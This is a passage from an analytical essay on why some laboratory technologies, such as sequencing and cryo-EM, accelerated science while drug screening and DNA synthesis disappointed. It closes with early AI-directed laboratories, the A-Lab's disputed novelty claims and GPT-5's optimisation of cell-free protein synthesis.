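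The archive also has to keep gaining the kinds of structures that later programs need. Mohnen and Gans found that cryo-EM structures and structures showing new shapes or bound molecules became more common after AlphaFold 2, which should help later programs with the structures they predict least well. Structures from unexplored protein families became rarer. A laboratory that solves one pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to whoever trains the next program.

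## Drug screening and DNA synthesis as contrasting cases

Drug companies and makers of synthetic DNA also automated their work in the 1980s and 1990s, hoping for gains like those in sequencing. Drug companies became far faster at making and testing compounds, yet each new drug kept costing them more. DNA synthesis has been harder to speed up.

### Making and testing compounds in bulk

Most drugs are small molecules, and chemists used to make candidates one at a time. Combinatorial chemistry makes many at once from interchangeable parts. In one common version, a chemist divides a batch of tiny plastic beads among 100 tubes and attaches a different chemical building block in each tube. The chemist then mixes all the beads and repeats the process to add a second block, then a third. These 300 reactions produce a million (100 × 100 × 100) different compounds, with one kind on each bead.

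High-throughput screening tests many compounds against a protein that a company believes matters in a disease. Robots put a little of the protein into each of thousands of small wells and add a different compound to each one. A detector then checks each well for a signal, such as a change in brightness, that appears when a compound blocks the protein. Chemists make variants of the compounds that produce a signal, called "hits", to improve them, and the best go on to tests in animals and then in patients.

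Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite estimates that combinatorial chemistry increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of screening a collection of compounds has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Their list of improved tools also includes the two successes described in earlier sections. Sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s, and calculating a protein's structure from X-ray data took less than a thousandth of the labour it had fifty years before.

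### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell, a neuroscientist who had become a drug-industry analyst, and three colleagues compared these gains with what the industry produced. They counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for every billion dollars the industry spent on research and development, after adjusting for inflation. From 1950 to 2010 that number halved about every nine years. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. Sixty years at that rate give

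2^(60/9) ≈ 100

which agrees with the roughly hundredfold fall that Scannell, in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, reports for the whole period.

The FDA kept approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, but the industry spent more and more to get each one. Failed candidates account for most of the cost. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), a company document that argues for wider use of AI in the life sciences, puts the full path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical development.

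On those figures, the bottleneck formula would have predicted a modest gain from faster chemistry and screening. Even if all the work before the trials had taken no time, the path would have been only 1.4 to 1.8 times faster. The formula cannot explain a decline, because speeding up one step never makes the whole process slower. Something else must have outweighed the gain, or the gain must have been smaller than it appeared.

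### How well a test predicts results in patients

Scannell and Bosley argue that the industry's tests got worse at picking drugs that work, even as they got faster. They treat drug discovery as a series of decisions about which candidates to keep. Each candidate has a score on a laboratory test and a second score, unknown until late in the trials, for how well it would do in patients. The correlation between the two, ρ, is the test's predictive validity. If ρ is 0, the test is no better than a lottery. If ρ is 1, it ranks the candidates exactly as trials in patients would. The company keeps every candidate whose test score is above a threshold, and the model calculates

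share of good decisions = (kept candidates that would work) / (all kept candidates)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drug candidates would work in patients, and a company keeps the 100 that score highest on a test. If the test is useless, 10 of those 100 would work. If ρ is 0.9, Scannell and Bosley find that the company has to test 14 candidates for each good one it keeps, so about 70 of the 100 would work.

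Several weaker tests in a row don't match one stronger test. Two tests, each with a correlation of 0.7, require 33 candidates for each good one, and three tests at 0.6 require 70. Each extra test removes some bad candidates but also some that would have worked.

The gap becomes very wide with four tests in a row. If all the correlations are 0.9, the company tests 22 candidates for each good one it finds, and 91 per cent of those that pass would work. If they are 0.3, it has to make and test about 739, roughly 34 times as many, and 48 per cent of those that pass would work. About half of the compounds it takes into the next, more expensive stage would therefore fail.

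In practice, good candidates are usually much rarer than one in ten. The next table applies the model to a collection in which one candidate in 100 would work, one of the cases Scannell and Bosley study. The columns stand for throughput, because a company has to test 100,000 candidates to keep only the best one in 100,000. Each entry is the share of kept candidates that would work.

| Predictive validity (ρ) | Keeping the best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
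|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

A company that uses a test with a correlation of 0.6 and tests 1,000 candidates for each one it keeps makes a good choice 35 per cent of the time. If it moves to a faster test with a correlation of 0.5 and tests ten times as many candidates, its success rate is still 35 per cent. Extra throughput compensates much less when the correlation is low. With a test at 0.2, increasing throughput a hundredfold achieves less than raising the correlation to 0.3. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would regard a tenfold rise in throughput as a big advance, but would consider a difference of 0.1 in correlation too small to notice amid experimental noise.

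High throughput is still worth having when the test is good. In the table, a hundredfold increase in throughput adds 32 percentage points at 0.6 but only about 2 at 0.2.

### Why the tests might have got worse

Scannell and Bosley's explanation is that good tests fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Researchers used animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure to identify drugs that worked well in people. Those drugs became so cheap once their patents expired that companies had little reason to look for better ones. Research moved to conditions such as advanced Alzheimer's disease and many solid tumours, where the laboratory models are poor. Poor models can stay in use for decades because they don't lead to drugs good enough to end the search.

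Scannell also thinks that the industry chose worse tests because they were easier to automate. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he told Lubroth about the pharmacologist James Black, whose team tested some drugs for reducing stomach acid in live animals in the early 1970s. The team could measure acid production, the drug's path through the body and its side effects at once, but each round was slow and covered very few compounds. By the 1990s, companies first looked for the compound that bound most tightly to an isolated protein and left the rest of the biology until later. Some of these compounds had serious faults that later chemistry could not fix.

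The choice of protein could also be wrong. Companies often pick a target because of published laboratory work, and *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes two attempts by industry researchers to check such work. In one, the researchers found major discrepancies with the published data in more than two-thirds of 57 projects. In the other, they could reproduce the main findings of only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. These rates are rough because "reproducibility" has no agreed definition, but a screen against the wrong protein will fail however many compounds it covers.

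The weak point of the argument is that nobody has measured predictive validity over the decades. To do so, researchers would have to give patients a large sample of compounds, including those that had failed in the laboratory. Scannell and Bosley concede that any estimate will be an educated guess at best. Their model shows that a modest fall in validity could have cancelled the gains from chemistry and screening, but does not show that this happened. They mostly got similar results with other statistical distributions, so the sensitivity to ρ does not depend on a single choice of distribution.

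### Rival explanations

Faith in brute-force screening was only one of several causes named in the 2012 paper. Another was the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which a new drug has to compete with every good old one. When a patent expires, the generic version usually settles at about a tenth of the branded price. According to Scannell, generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90 per cent. Companies discovered nearly all antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, so each new drug of these kinds has to beat a cheap and effective alternative.

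Regulation is another possible explanation. After the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, the United States tightened its drug law in 1962, and later scandals brought more requirements that regulators rarely relaxed. In recent decades, the evidence that companies must gather before the FDA's review is a more plausible burden than the review itself. OpenAI reports that the review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. Clinical trials, however, lengthened from an average of 83.1 months in 2008 to 2013 to 89.8 months in 2014 to 2018. Scannell now thinks that blaming the regulator is unfair, since the rules reflect what society will accept. In the 1950s doctors could try compounds on patients in ways that would horrify people today, and this may have been very productive.

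The remaining cause in the 2012 paper was a habit of responding to problems by adding money and staff, which profits were high enough to support for decades.

These explanations are hard to separate from Scannell and Bosley's. In their model, a stronger competitor raises the standard a new drug must meet, so fewer candidates can succeed. The table includes a test with a validity of 0.5, used by a company that keeps the best 1 in 1,000 candidates. If the proportion of all candidates able to meet the standard fell from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the share of good decisions would drop from 23 per cent to about 5. The result would be the same if the standard had not changed but the test's validity had fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. The record of approvals and spending therefore cannot show how much of the decline came from worse tests and how much from better old drugs.

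Failure rates don't settle the question either. Scannell and Bosley write that candidates are more likely to fail in trials than in the 1970s, but according to Lubroth's summary of the 2012 paper, clinical success rates have stayed flat for fifty years. *Need for NAMs* collected failure rates for periods between 1963 and 2017 from 25 publications, and the samples ranged from 58 to 21,143 compounds. With data this uneven, a small change over the decades would be hard to see. But even a flat rate is disappointing after an 800-fold gain in chemistry, if the purpose of making more compounds was to choose better ones.

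### The decline stops

The fall in drugs per billion dollars ended around 2010. Pammolli (2020) described early signs of a turn, including a steady rise in new drugs approved each year and the use of biomarkers in cancer research, which help doctors match drugs to patients. Scannell writes in his essay that annual approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, from 20 to 30 a year before then. He told Lubroth more recently that drugs per billion dollars have "bumped around flat" since 2010. If approvals doubled and the ratio stayed level, inflation-adjusted spending must have roughly doubled too. Even a flat ratio is an improvement, because under the old trend a billion dollars in 2026 would buy less than a third of the new drugs it bought in 2010.

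The number of approvals may overstate the recovery, because the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly since companies have turned to rare diseases. Financial returns suggest a less healthy industry. They were very good from at least the 1960s until about 2000, then declined, and Scannell thinks that in recent years they were probably below what investors could have earned elsewhere. They may have risen lately, mainly because of GLP-1s, the new weight-loss and diabetes drugs.

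The recovery fits the predictive-validity argument fairly well. Companies made progress on cancers and rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, where a laboratory model can reproduce the fault that makes patients ill. Genetic evidence for a target is also associated with a higher chance of approval. But regulators often accept smaller trials for rare diseases, and old drugs for them are scarce, so we would expect progress there under the rival explanations too. Cheaper sequencing probably contributed by showing which patients share a fault. If so, the instrument helped by improving the quality of the test, decades after the industry had hoped to gain from testing more compounds.

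### Why writing DNA is harder than reading it

DNA synthesis makes a strand with a sequence that the customer chooses. In the standard chemical method, strands grow on a solid surface, one base per cycle:

1. A chemical removes a block from the end of every strand.
2. The machine adds the next base, which carries a block of its own, so that only one can attach.
3. Another chemical caps the strands that failed to take up the base, so that they stop growing.
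4. A further reaction makes the new bond stable.

DNA synthesis adds one base per cycle, much like Solexa's sequencing, and both work less well at greater lengths. If 99.5 per cent of the strands take up the base in each cycle, 37 per cent reach 200 bases and fewer than 1 per cent reach 1,000, the length of a fairly short gene. Makers therefore produce short strands, called oligonucleotides or oligos, and join them into genes.

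The finished strands also contain wrong or missing bases. If one base in 500 is wrong, to take a round figure, only 14 per cent of 1,000-base genes will be entirely correct, and only about one in 400 at 3,000 bases. Software can correct a sequencer's errors by comparing repeated reads of the same stretch of DNA, but 30 faulty molecules can't be averaged into a correct one. Labs usually put the assembled genes into bacteria, then pick single colonies and sequence them until they find a correct copy, which takes about seven colonies per gene at 14 per cent. Better chemistry and enzymes that remove mismatched strands reduce the number, but labs still have to pick colonies, a step that massively parallel sequencing had made unnecessary for reading DNA.

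The other difficulty is recovering the product. A sequencer produces data, and its operator discards the DNA after the run, but a synthesizer's product is the DNA itself. Manufacturers can grow thousands of different oligos in parallel on the surface of an array, much as a sequencer reads clusters in parallel, but the amounts are tiny and all the oligos come off the surface in one mixture. To build a particular gene, someone has to separate its oligos from the mixture, copy them, join them, check the result and send it to the customer in its own tube. Making ten times as many genes therefore takes ten times as many assemblies and checks, whereas extra clusters on a sequencer don't add work in this way.

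Arrays do scale well when the customer wants a mixture. A Perturb-seq screen, for example, needs thousands of different guide sequences in one tube and can tolerate some faulty ones.

The market for synthetic DNA is also smaller than the market for sequencing. Every patient, virus and tumour is something new to sequence, and anyone can collect a sample without understanding it first, whereas a customer ordering a gene has to know which sequence they want. Because bacteria will copy that sequence almost for free, the customer needs to buy it only once. The fixed costs of designing, assembling and checking a gene therefore fall on a single order, just as the PSI centres' fixed costs for most proteins fell on a single structure.

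### Carlson's curves

Rob Carlson, who has long tracked the prices of reading and writing DNA, updated his graphs on synthesis.cc in 2025. Until recently, companies built most synthetic genes from oligos made in relatively large volumes on columns. They can now readily use oligos made on arrays, but Carlson finds the price of these hard to determine. People in the industry quote figures from $0.00001 to $0.001 per base, a hundredfold range.

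Even the lowest of those prices, $10,000 per billion bases, is far higher than the $3 per billion that a buyer could expect to pay for sequencing in August 2025. Thirty-fold coverage raises the cost of reading to $90 per billion positions, but writing is still more than 100 times as expensive at the bottom of the price range and more than 10,000 times at the top. These prices are for raw oligos. A 1,000-base gene needs roughly 2,000 bases of them to cover both strands, which would cost between 2 cents and $2. Customers pay much more than that for a finished gene, so cheaper oligos alone would hardly lower the price.

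Carlson's other graph tracks productivity, in bases per person per day on machines that anyone can buy. Sequencing productivity has risen much faster than Moore's law in recent years. He has added no synthesis data since 2008, because he knows of no new instruments or relevant performance figures released since then. The French company DNA Script has in fact sold a benchtop synthesizer since 2021, but it makes at most 96 short strands per run, so it would not have changed the graph much.

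Although the data are missing, Carlson thinks that productivity in DNA synthesis must have risen substantially on machines that companies built for their own use. These companies sell DNA, so they have no need to publish how fast they make it, whereas firms that sell sequencers advertise their machines' output. Selling DNA rather than the machines also limits who can benefit from the progress, because a laboratory can buy its own parallel sequencer but usually has to order a gene and wait for it.

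### What held each field back

Drug screening and DNA synthesis fell short for different reasons. In drug discovery, making and testing compounds became much cheaper and companies did far more of it, but screening results remained a poor guide to what would happen in patients. A tenfold faster screen would do little for a company whose test has a predictive validity of 0.2. Customers for synthetic DNA mostly know what they want and can check whether they have received it. Their difficulty is that each molecule has to be correct, separate and delivered, and too few people order new ones to spread the cost. A tenfold faster synthesizer would help them at once if it also assembled and checked the DNA.

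## What the successful cases have in common

Sequencing, cryo-EM and fragment screening each greatly increased their field's output, while drug screening and DNA synthesis disappointed. The automated pipelines of the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) fall in between, because they made structures cheaper but lost most of their proteins before producing a structure. Eight features might explain the difference. An explanatory feature should be present in the successes and missing from the failures, but most of the eight don't fit that pattern.

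| Feature | Sequencing | Crystallography pipelines | Fragment screening | Cryo-EM | Drug screening | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples can be made uniform | Yes | No | Yes, once the protein crystallizes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Digital readout with a known error rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For binding only | Yes |
| Process can be miniaturized and run in parallel | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | For short strands |
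| One agreed measure of progress | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Yes, but misleading | Partly |
| Long public funding before a market existed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Unclear |
| Demand grows as the price falls | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| Compulsory open deposition | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Readout that many other experiments can use | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Does not apply |

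### The cells open to dispute

Miniaturization and parallel working made sequencing cheap, but drug screening had both, along with compounds uniform enough for one procedure to test them all. Its readout is harder to judge because a laboratory can learn how often a test wrongly reports a hit, but not how often a hit will fail in patients, which is the error that matters. DNA synthesis gets a "yes" for its readout because customers can check the product by sequencing it. Cryo-EM gets only a "partly" for parallel working because the hundreds of particles in one image are usually all the same protein.

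An agreed measure of progress helped sequencing keep its funding, a benefit that had little to do with engineering. The historian Michael Fortun, whom November cites, argued in 1999 that genomics researchers had measured their progress by speed and cost from the beginning, partly because the Human Genome Project had no coherent mission of its own. November adds that this suited legislators, who rarely plan beyond their current term. But a measure that keeps a field funded can still be a poor guide to usefulness, as it was for drug companies that counted the compounds they tested.

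Resolution, the measure used for cryo-EM, also has a weakness. Laboratories develop their methods on apoferritin, a stable hollow sphere that is easy to align, so a record set on it is a poor predictor of the resolution for an ordinary protein. Patwardhan and colleagues find that the best resolutions in the archive occur at around 500 kDa, where the many apoferritin entries also lie.

Public money supported all the successes, but it also paid for the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI), so long-term public funding is not enough. The entry for DNA synthesis is "unclear" because companies did much of the recent development and have published little about it. Growing demand doesn't guarantee success either, since drug companies bought far more screening as it got cheaper, and screening was not one of the successes.

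Compulsory data deposition comes closest to separating the successes from the failures, because both failures lack it and all the successes have at least most of it. Sequencing gets only "mostly" because the Bermuda agreement covered just the genome project's centres, and hospitals can't publish their patients' genomes. But it is hard to see how deposition could have caused the difference. The price of sequencing fell because of new chemistry and cameras, and would probably have fallen just as fast if laboratories had kept their data private. Deposition is more likely to be a sign of publicly funded science, where funders and journals can insist on it. It did make the data much more useful later, most obviously for training AlphaFold. Drug companies might have learned sooner which tests to trust if they had pooled data on their failed compounds, though nobody has tried this on a large enough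 scale to find out.

Sequencing went much further than the other successes partly because only its readout can be used in a very wide range of other experiments. Such wide use depends partly on compatibility with existing tools. In *The software space of science*, Wu and Murray (2026) mapped the use of 520 programs across 1.3 million papers and found that each discipline works with a characteristic set of tools. They also conclude from a review of earlier research that merit is necessary for a tool to spread but far from sufficient. SOLiD is an example, because its output was strings of colours that ordinary programs could not use.

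### What the failures lacked

Apart from deposition, no single feature in the table explains both failures. Drug screening fell short on the value of its results, while DNA synthesis fell short on the work each additional gene required and the demand for it. The cases therefore fit better with the view that a technology has to meet three conditions together.

| Case | Result answers the user's question | Next item needs little extra work | Users keep wanting more |
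|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Crystallography pipelines | Sometimes | No | Weakly |
| Fragment screening | Yes | Yes, for the same protein | Yes |
| Cryo-EM | Usually | Partly | Yes |
| Drug screening | Poorly | Yes | Yes |
| DNA synthesis | Yes | No, for separate genes | Weakly |

Comparing different uses of the same technology gives better evidence for these conditions than comparing whole fields, because the instruments and people are much the same. The PSI centres and Britain's XChem service both used robots at synchrotrons and deposited their results in the same archive, but XChem got far more out of the equipment because it kept measuring the same protein. An array of DNA strands is more useful to a researcher who wants the mixture for a Perturb-seq screen than to one who wants a single gene. A sequencer is equally fast for a hospital comparing two infections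 and for a doctor looking for the cause of a rare disease, but the hospital gains much more from it.

### Uniform and individual preparation

The successful cases differ most in how samples are prepared for measurement. Sequencing uses nearly the same preparation for every sample, while structural biology needs a different one for each protein.

DNA is easier than protein to prepare by a standard method because of its chemistry. Every base in a DNA strand is attached to the same kind of backbone, and the order of the bases has only a small effect on how a fragment dissolves or takes up an adapter, so laboratories can handle fragments with different sequences in much the same way. In a protein, the order of the amino acids determines whether the chain dissolves, holds its shape or clumps. Biologists want to see a protein's shape because it is specific to that protein, but the same differences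 between proteins keep any standard preparation from working on all of them. More money would not have made the proteins in the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) as uniform as DNA.

In fragment screening, each result costs F/n + c, where F is the cost of working out a preparation, n is the number of results that share it, and c is the cost of each measurement. A machine that lowers c therefore saves a larger percentage as n grows. Suppose that F is $100,000 and a new machine cuts c from $100 to $10. If every sample needs its own preparation, the cost of a result falls from $100,100 to $100,010, or less than 0.1 per cent. If a thousand results share a preparation, the cost falls from $200 to $110, or 45 per cent. If a million share it, the cost falls by about 90 per cent.

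For sequencing, n includes every sample that a standard kit can handle, which came to almost half a million in UK Biobank alone. For a fragment screen, n is the number of crystals of one protein. For most PSI targets, it was 1. For cryo-EM, n is slightly higher than 1 because one frozen sample can yield several shapes of the same molecule. But cryo-EM succeeded mainly by reducing F, since it needs no crystals.

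Having to prepare each protein individually also makes projects hard to plan. A laboratory that wants to sequence a human genome knows before it starts how many bases it has to read. But Patwardhan and colleagues explain that a cryo-EM group must make a first three-dimensional map of its protein before it can calculate how many images a given resolution will require.

Uniform procedures have limits in sequencing too. Formalin damages tumour DNA, and most of the working hours in the German insect survey went to sorting and grinding insects. Costs were high in both cases because, as with proteins, the samples arrived in a condition that did not suit the standard procedure.

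### Tools and ideas

The successful cases bear on an older argument about whether new tools drive science more than new ideas do. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science who began as a physics laboratory assistant, argued for tools in a 1983 lecture. His subject was people "with brains in their fingertips", who often brought about major breakthroughs, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *Derek J. de Solla Price*. The University of Houston's *Sarton and Sense*, a radio essay about the lecture, gives some of his examples. Engineers built steam engines without understanding them, and scientists developed thermodynamics to explain what the engines did. The electric battery did more for nineteenth-century chemistry than Lavoisier's theories.

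The physicist Freeman Dyson argued for the importance of tools in response to Thomas Kuhn, whose 1962 book on scientific revolutions treated changes of concept as central. In the 1990s Dyson counted seven major revolutions driven by concepts over 500 years, including those of Copernicus and Darwin, and about twenty driven by tools. *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (Dyson, 2012) returned to the subject and contrasted Kuhn with Peter Galison, a historian who studies the instruments of physics.

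Any count of scientific revolutions driven by tools depends on how one classifies the cases. Dyson included the discovery of DNA's structure because it relied on X-ray diffraction. But Watson and Crick found the structure by building models to fit X-ray pictures that other people had taken, so one could as easily classify it as a revolution driven by ideas.

Galison rejects the role of champion for tools. In *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, he argues that giving priority to either observation or theory forces the history of science into too narrow a pattern. According to a review of his work in American Scientist, he emphasizes how experimental techniques survive changes in theory. Sequencing offers a parallel, since Solexa's method and Sanger's both use stopping bases.

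The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, responding to Dyson in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, suggested that tools matter most in subjects too complicated for theory to get far, and that periods led by tools alternate with periods led by ideas. He wrote in 2012 that a theory of protein folding was still to come. AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the folded shapes without supplying that theory. It learned from decades of instrument data, which supports Dyson's emphasis on tools, but it also depended on the idea that positions in a protein that mutate together probably touch.

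Alexander Krauss, who studies scientific methods at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, traced the origins of more than 350 fields in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025) and found that they consistently began with a new method or tool. He concludes that the pace at which new fields open depends mainly on how fast scientists create tools. About a quarter of his fields are themselves methods, such as X-ray crystallography and econometrics, and began with a new method by definition, so the evidence for his conclusion comes from the other three-quarters.

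Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, examined 533 discoveries that won Nobel prizes between 1901 and 2022 and classed 149 of them, or 28 per cent, as methods. Of ten tools he studied in detail, including the electron microscope and X-ray diffraction, most had cost less than $1,000 to develop at 2025 prices. Those prices cover only the first working version, so they are consistent with the long public funding behind the successes in the table. Ernst Ruska's first electron microscope cost about $2,800 in today's money, whereas one of the best modern cryo-EM instruments costs millions to set up. Inventing an instrument can be cheap even when making it good enough for routine use takes decades and a great deal of money.

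The main problem with this evidence is that Krauss chose nine of the ten tools because they led to the most later Nobel prizes. The tenth, a way of copying DNA called PCR, replaced an older particle detector on the list because it was more recent. Such a sample can show what successful tools have in common, but not how often a new tool leads to anything, because it leaves out cases like combinatorial chemistry. Tracing fields back to their tools has the same weakness, since it misses tools that started no field.

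A tool can also be necessary without determining how fast research moves. UK Biobank needs cheap sequencing, but its researchers still have to wait for participants to age.

Evidence about timing is more persuasive. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), also by Krauss, finds that breakthroughs that seem lucky tend to come soon after the tool that made them possible, and that other researchers could have reached them with the same tool. About one in six major discoveries involved a reported moment of luck. The short gap between tool and discovery matters because a century-old tool could not explain why the discovery came when it did.

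Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, used a text classifier on more than 3 million papers and found that the share whose main contribution was a new method rose from about 20 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2019. Among the most-cited 1 per cent of papers, the share grew by 0.11 percentage points a year before 1988 and by 3.42 points a year from then until 1991. They attribute the surge to cheap computers, digital instruments and projects such as the human genome. Such an abrupt jump could also come from a change in how databases recorded older papers, though the team compared two databases to guard against such errors. The study gives stronger evidence of growth in publishing about methods than of methods driving discovery, because methods papers made up between 30 and 50 per cent of papers at every level of citation, including the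 least-cited 1 per cent.

Sequencing and structural biology support a weaker claim than Dyson's or Krauss's. New instruments let researchers ask questions that nobody could have asked before, but each instrument was built on ideas, such as the reversible stop in Solexa's chemistry or the statistics in RELION. The drug industry had the tools but lacked good ideas about which proteins mattered in disease.

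### Six cases chosen with hindsight

The comparison of the six cases suffers from the same bias as Krauss's sample. Sequencing and cryo-EM became precedents because they succeeded. Drug screening and DNA synthesis are useful correctives, but they are also well known, and instruments that failed quietly leave few records to study. Even within sequencing, the 454 and SOLiD machines shared most of the features in the sequencing column with Illumina's, including parallel working and growing demand, but both were discontinued. The features may help explain why a field speeds up, but they are little use for predicting which machine will do it.

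Six cases are also too few to rule out coincidence. Suppose that features were scattered at random over the five cases with a clear outcome, and that each feature fell on three of them. A given feature would then have a one in ten chance of landing on exactly the three successes. With eight such features, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57

Even if none of the eight features mattered, we should therefore expect about one of them to separate the successes from the failures perfectly, as compulsory deposition nearly does. The same objection applies to the three conditions, which were easier to see once the results were known. Comparisons between different uses of the same equipment are somewhat safer, but there are only a few.

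The cases aren't independent, so counting them separately makes the evidence look broader than it is. Three of the six involve determining protein structures and share one archive, and fragment screening grew out of the same automated beamlines as the crystallography pipelines.

Hindsight also affects how people fill in the cells. In 1956 James Shannon, director of the US National Institutes of Health, wanted to buy an IBM computer for its researchers. According to November, the heads of its institutes objected that they had no significant projects for it. Shannon paid for it from a discretionary fund, and because no institute would give it space, it went into the basement of a building used for storing animals. Three years later the agency rejected an application from Robert Ledley, a dentist trained in physics, for a computing centre that would have worked on sequencing, among other things.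 Anyone scoring demand for computers in biology in those years would have recorded none. In the 1990s many drug companies would have recorded demand for the readout of a screening test.

A fairer test would be to score instruments that have not yet clearly succeeded or failed, such as the laser phase plate or the cheap 100 keV microscope, and check the scores in ten years.

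## AI-directed laboratories compared with the earlier cases

An AI-directed laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, is an automated laboratory in which an AI system analyses the results of experiments and chooses the next ones. Its robots, furnaces and detectors are mostly standard equipment, and the AI software is the newer part. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists the usual aims: to search a range of possible experiments efficiently, to optimise one or more quantities, or to learn a model that predicts outcomes from experimental conditions.

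People make three separate claims about AI and experimental science: that it will run existing instruments better, invent new ones, and make some measurements unnecessary. The AI-directed laboratories that have published results so far mostly test the first claim.

### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe its procedure:

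1. The team chooses target compounds that calculations predict to be stable, or very nearly so, and that should survive in air.
2. A program trained on published syntheses proposes up to five recipes for each target, by analogy with similar materials. Another program sets the temperature.
3. Robots weigh and mix the starting powders, heat them in one of four furnaces and grind the product.
4. An X-ray machine records the product's diffraction pattern, and software estimates how much of the product is the target.
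5. If the target makes up half of the product or less, an active-learning program proposes new recipes. It uses the reactions seen so far to avoid starting powders that get stuck at an unhelpful intermediate compound.

In 17 days the A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day. The paper originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets.

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, objected soon after publication, and he and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then tried to repeat the analysis. According to Chemistry World (2024), they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Part of their case was that the calculations behind the A-Lab's targets could represent only ordered arrangements, while in many inorganic crystals two metals share the same set of positions more or less at random. A known disordered material could therefore appear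 on the target list as a new, ordered one. Palgrave said this applied to two-thirds of the predictions.

They also criticised the automated Rietveld refinement, in which software adjusts a model of the crystals in a powder until the calculated diffraction pattern matches the measured one. Palgrave called its quality "very beginner". Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in the critique, thought the approach deserved high-level publication but that a knowledgeable person still had to check what each sample contained. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied that a human could certainly do a better refinement, but his team had set out to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself.

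In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After refining all the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called four inconclusive, which leaves 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent. They also state in the amended paper that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success.

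The critics were therefore right about novelty, but the claim that the A-Lab can make requested powders without help largely survived. The evidence for it is a re-analysis by the A-Lab's own team, though reviewers checked it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that future projects confirm their products with a second, independent kind of measurement, because diffraction alone can be ambiguous. The error over disorder has also recurred. The first compound that researchers made to demonstrate MatterGen, a materials-design program released in 2025, turned out to be a known disordered material.

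The A-Lab made 30 of its 36 compounds with recipes drawn from the literature, without needing to learn from its own experiments. Its active-learning program improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had failed to produce at all. Without that program, the A-Lab would have made 53 per cent of its targets.

### GPT-5 and cell-free protein synthesis

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. A laboratory breaks bacteria open, keeps the contents (the lysate), and adds DNA for the desired protein along with salts, amino acids and an energy source. The method is quick but expensive, and its many ingredients affect one another in ways that are hard to predict.

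In 2025 OpenAI connected its language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, most of which tested 78 mixtures four times each. The product was a protein that glows green, so a plate reader could measure the yield from its brightness. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next batch. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

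| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no data; staff later adjusted stock solutions to make results more consistent |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 had the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Staff added some ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Staff improved the DNA and the lysate, and gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper with the best existing recipe |
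| 5 | 62 | Little |
| 6 | 128 | Human experts wrote a rubric for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

The six rounds used 480 plates and, by the team's count, 29,527 different mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures for those rounds, but the preprint gives those figures as totals for the whole project.

The measure of success was

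cost per gram = cost per litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre

The best published recipe cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams, or $698 per gram. The best new recipe cost about $1,283 per litre and yielded 3.04 grams, or $422 per gram, which is 40 per cent less.

Some of the saving came from decisions made by Ginkgo's staff, not GPT-5. Lysate and DNA account for more than 90 per cent of the old recipe's cost. The staff wrote the robots' protocols, which put the same amounts of both in every well, with 25 per cent lysate instead of the old recipe's 30 and about 40 per cent less DNA. With the old amounts of both and the same protein yield, the new mixture would have cost about $530 per gram, a saving of 24 per cent. This split is only approximate, because the new mixture is partly why less lysate produced more protein. Staff had also improved the lysate and DNA before round 4,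 when performance jumped. GPT-5 gained its new tools and the rival recipe in the same round, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

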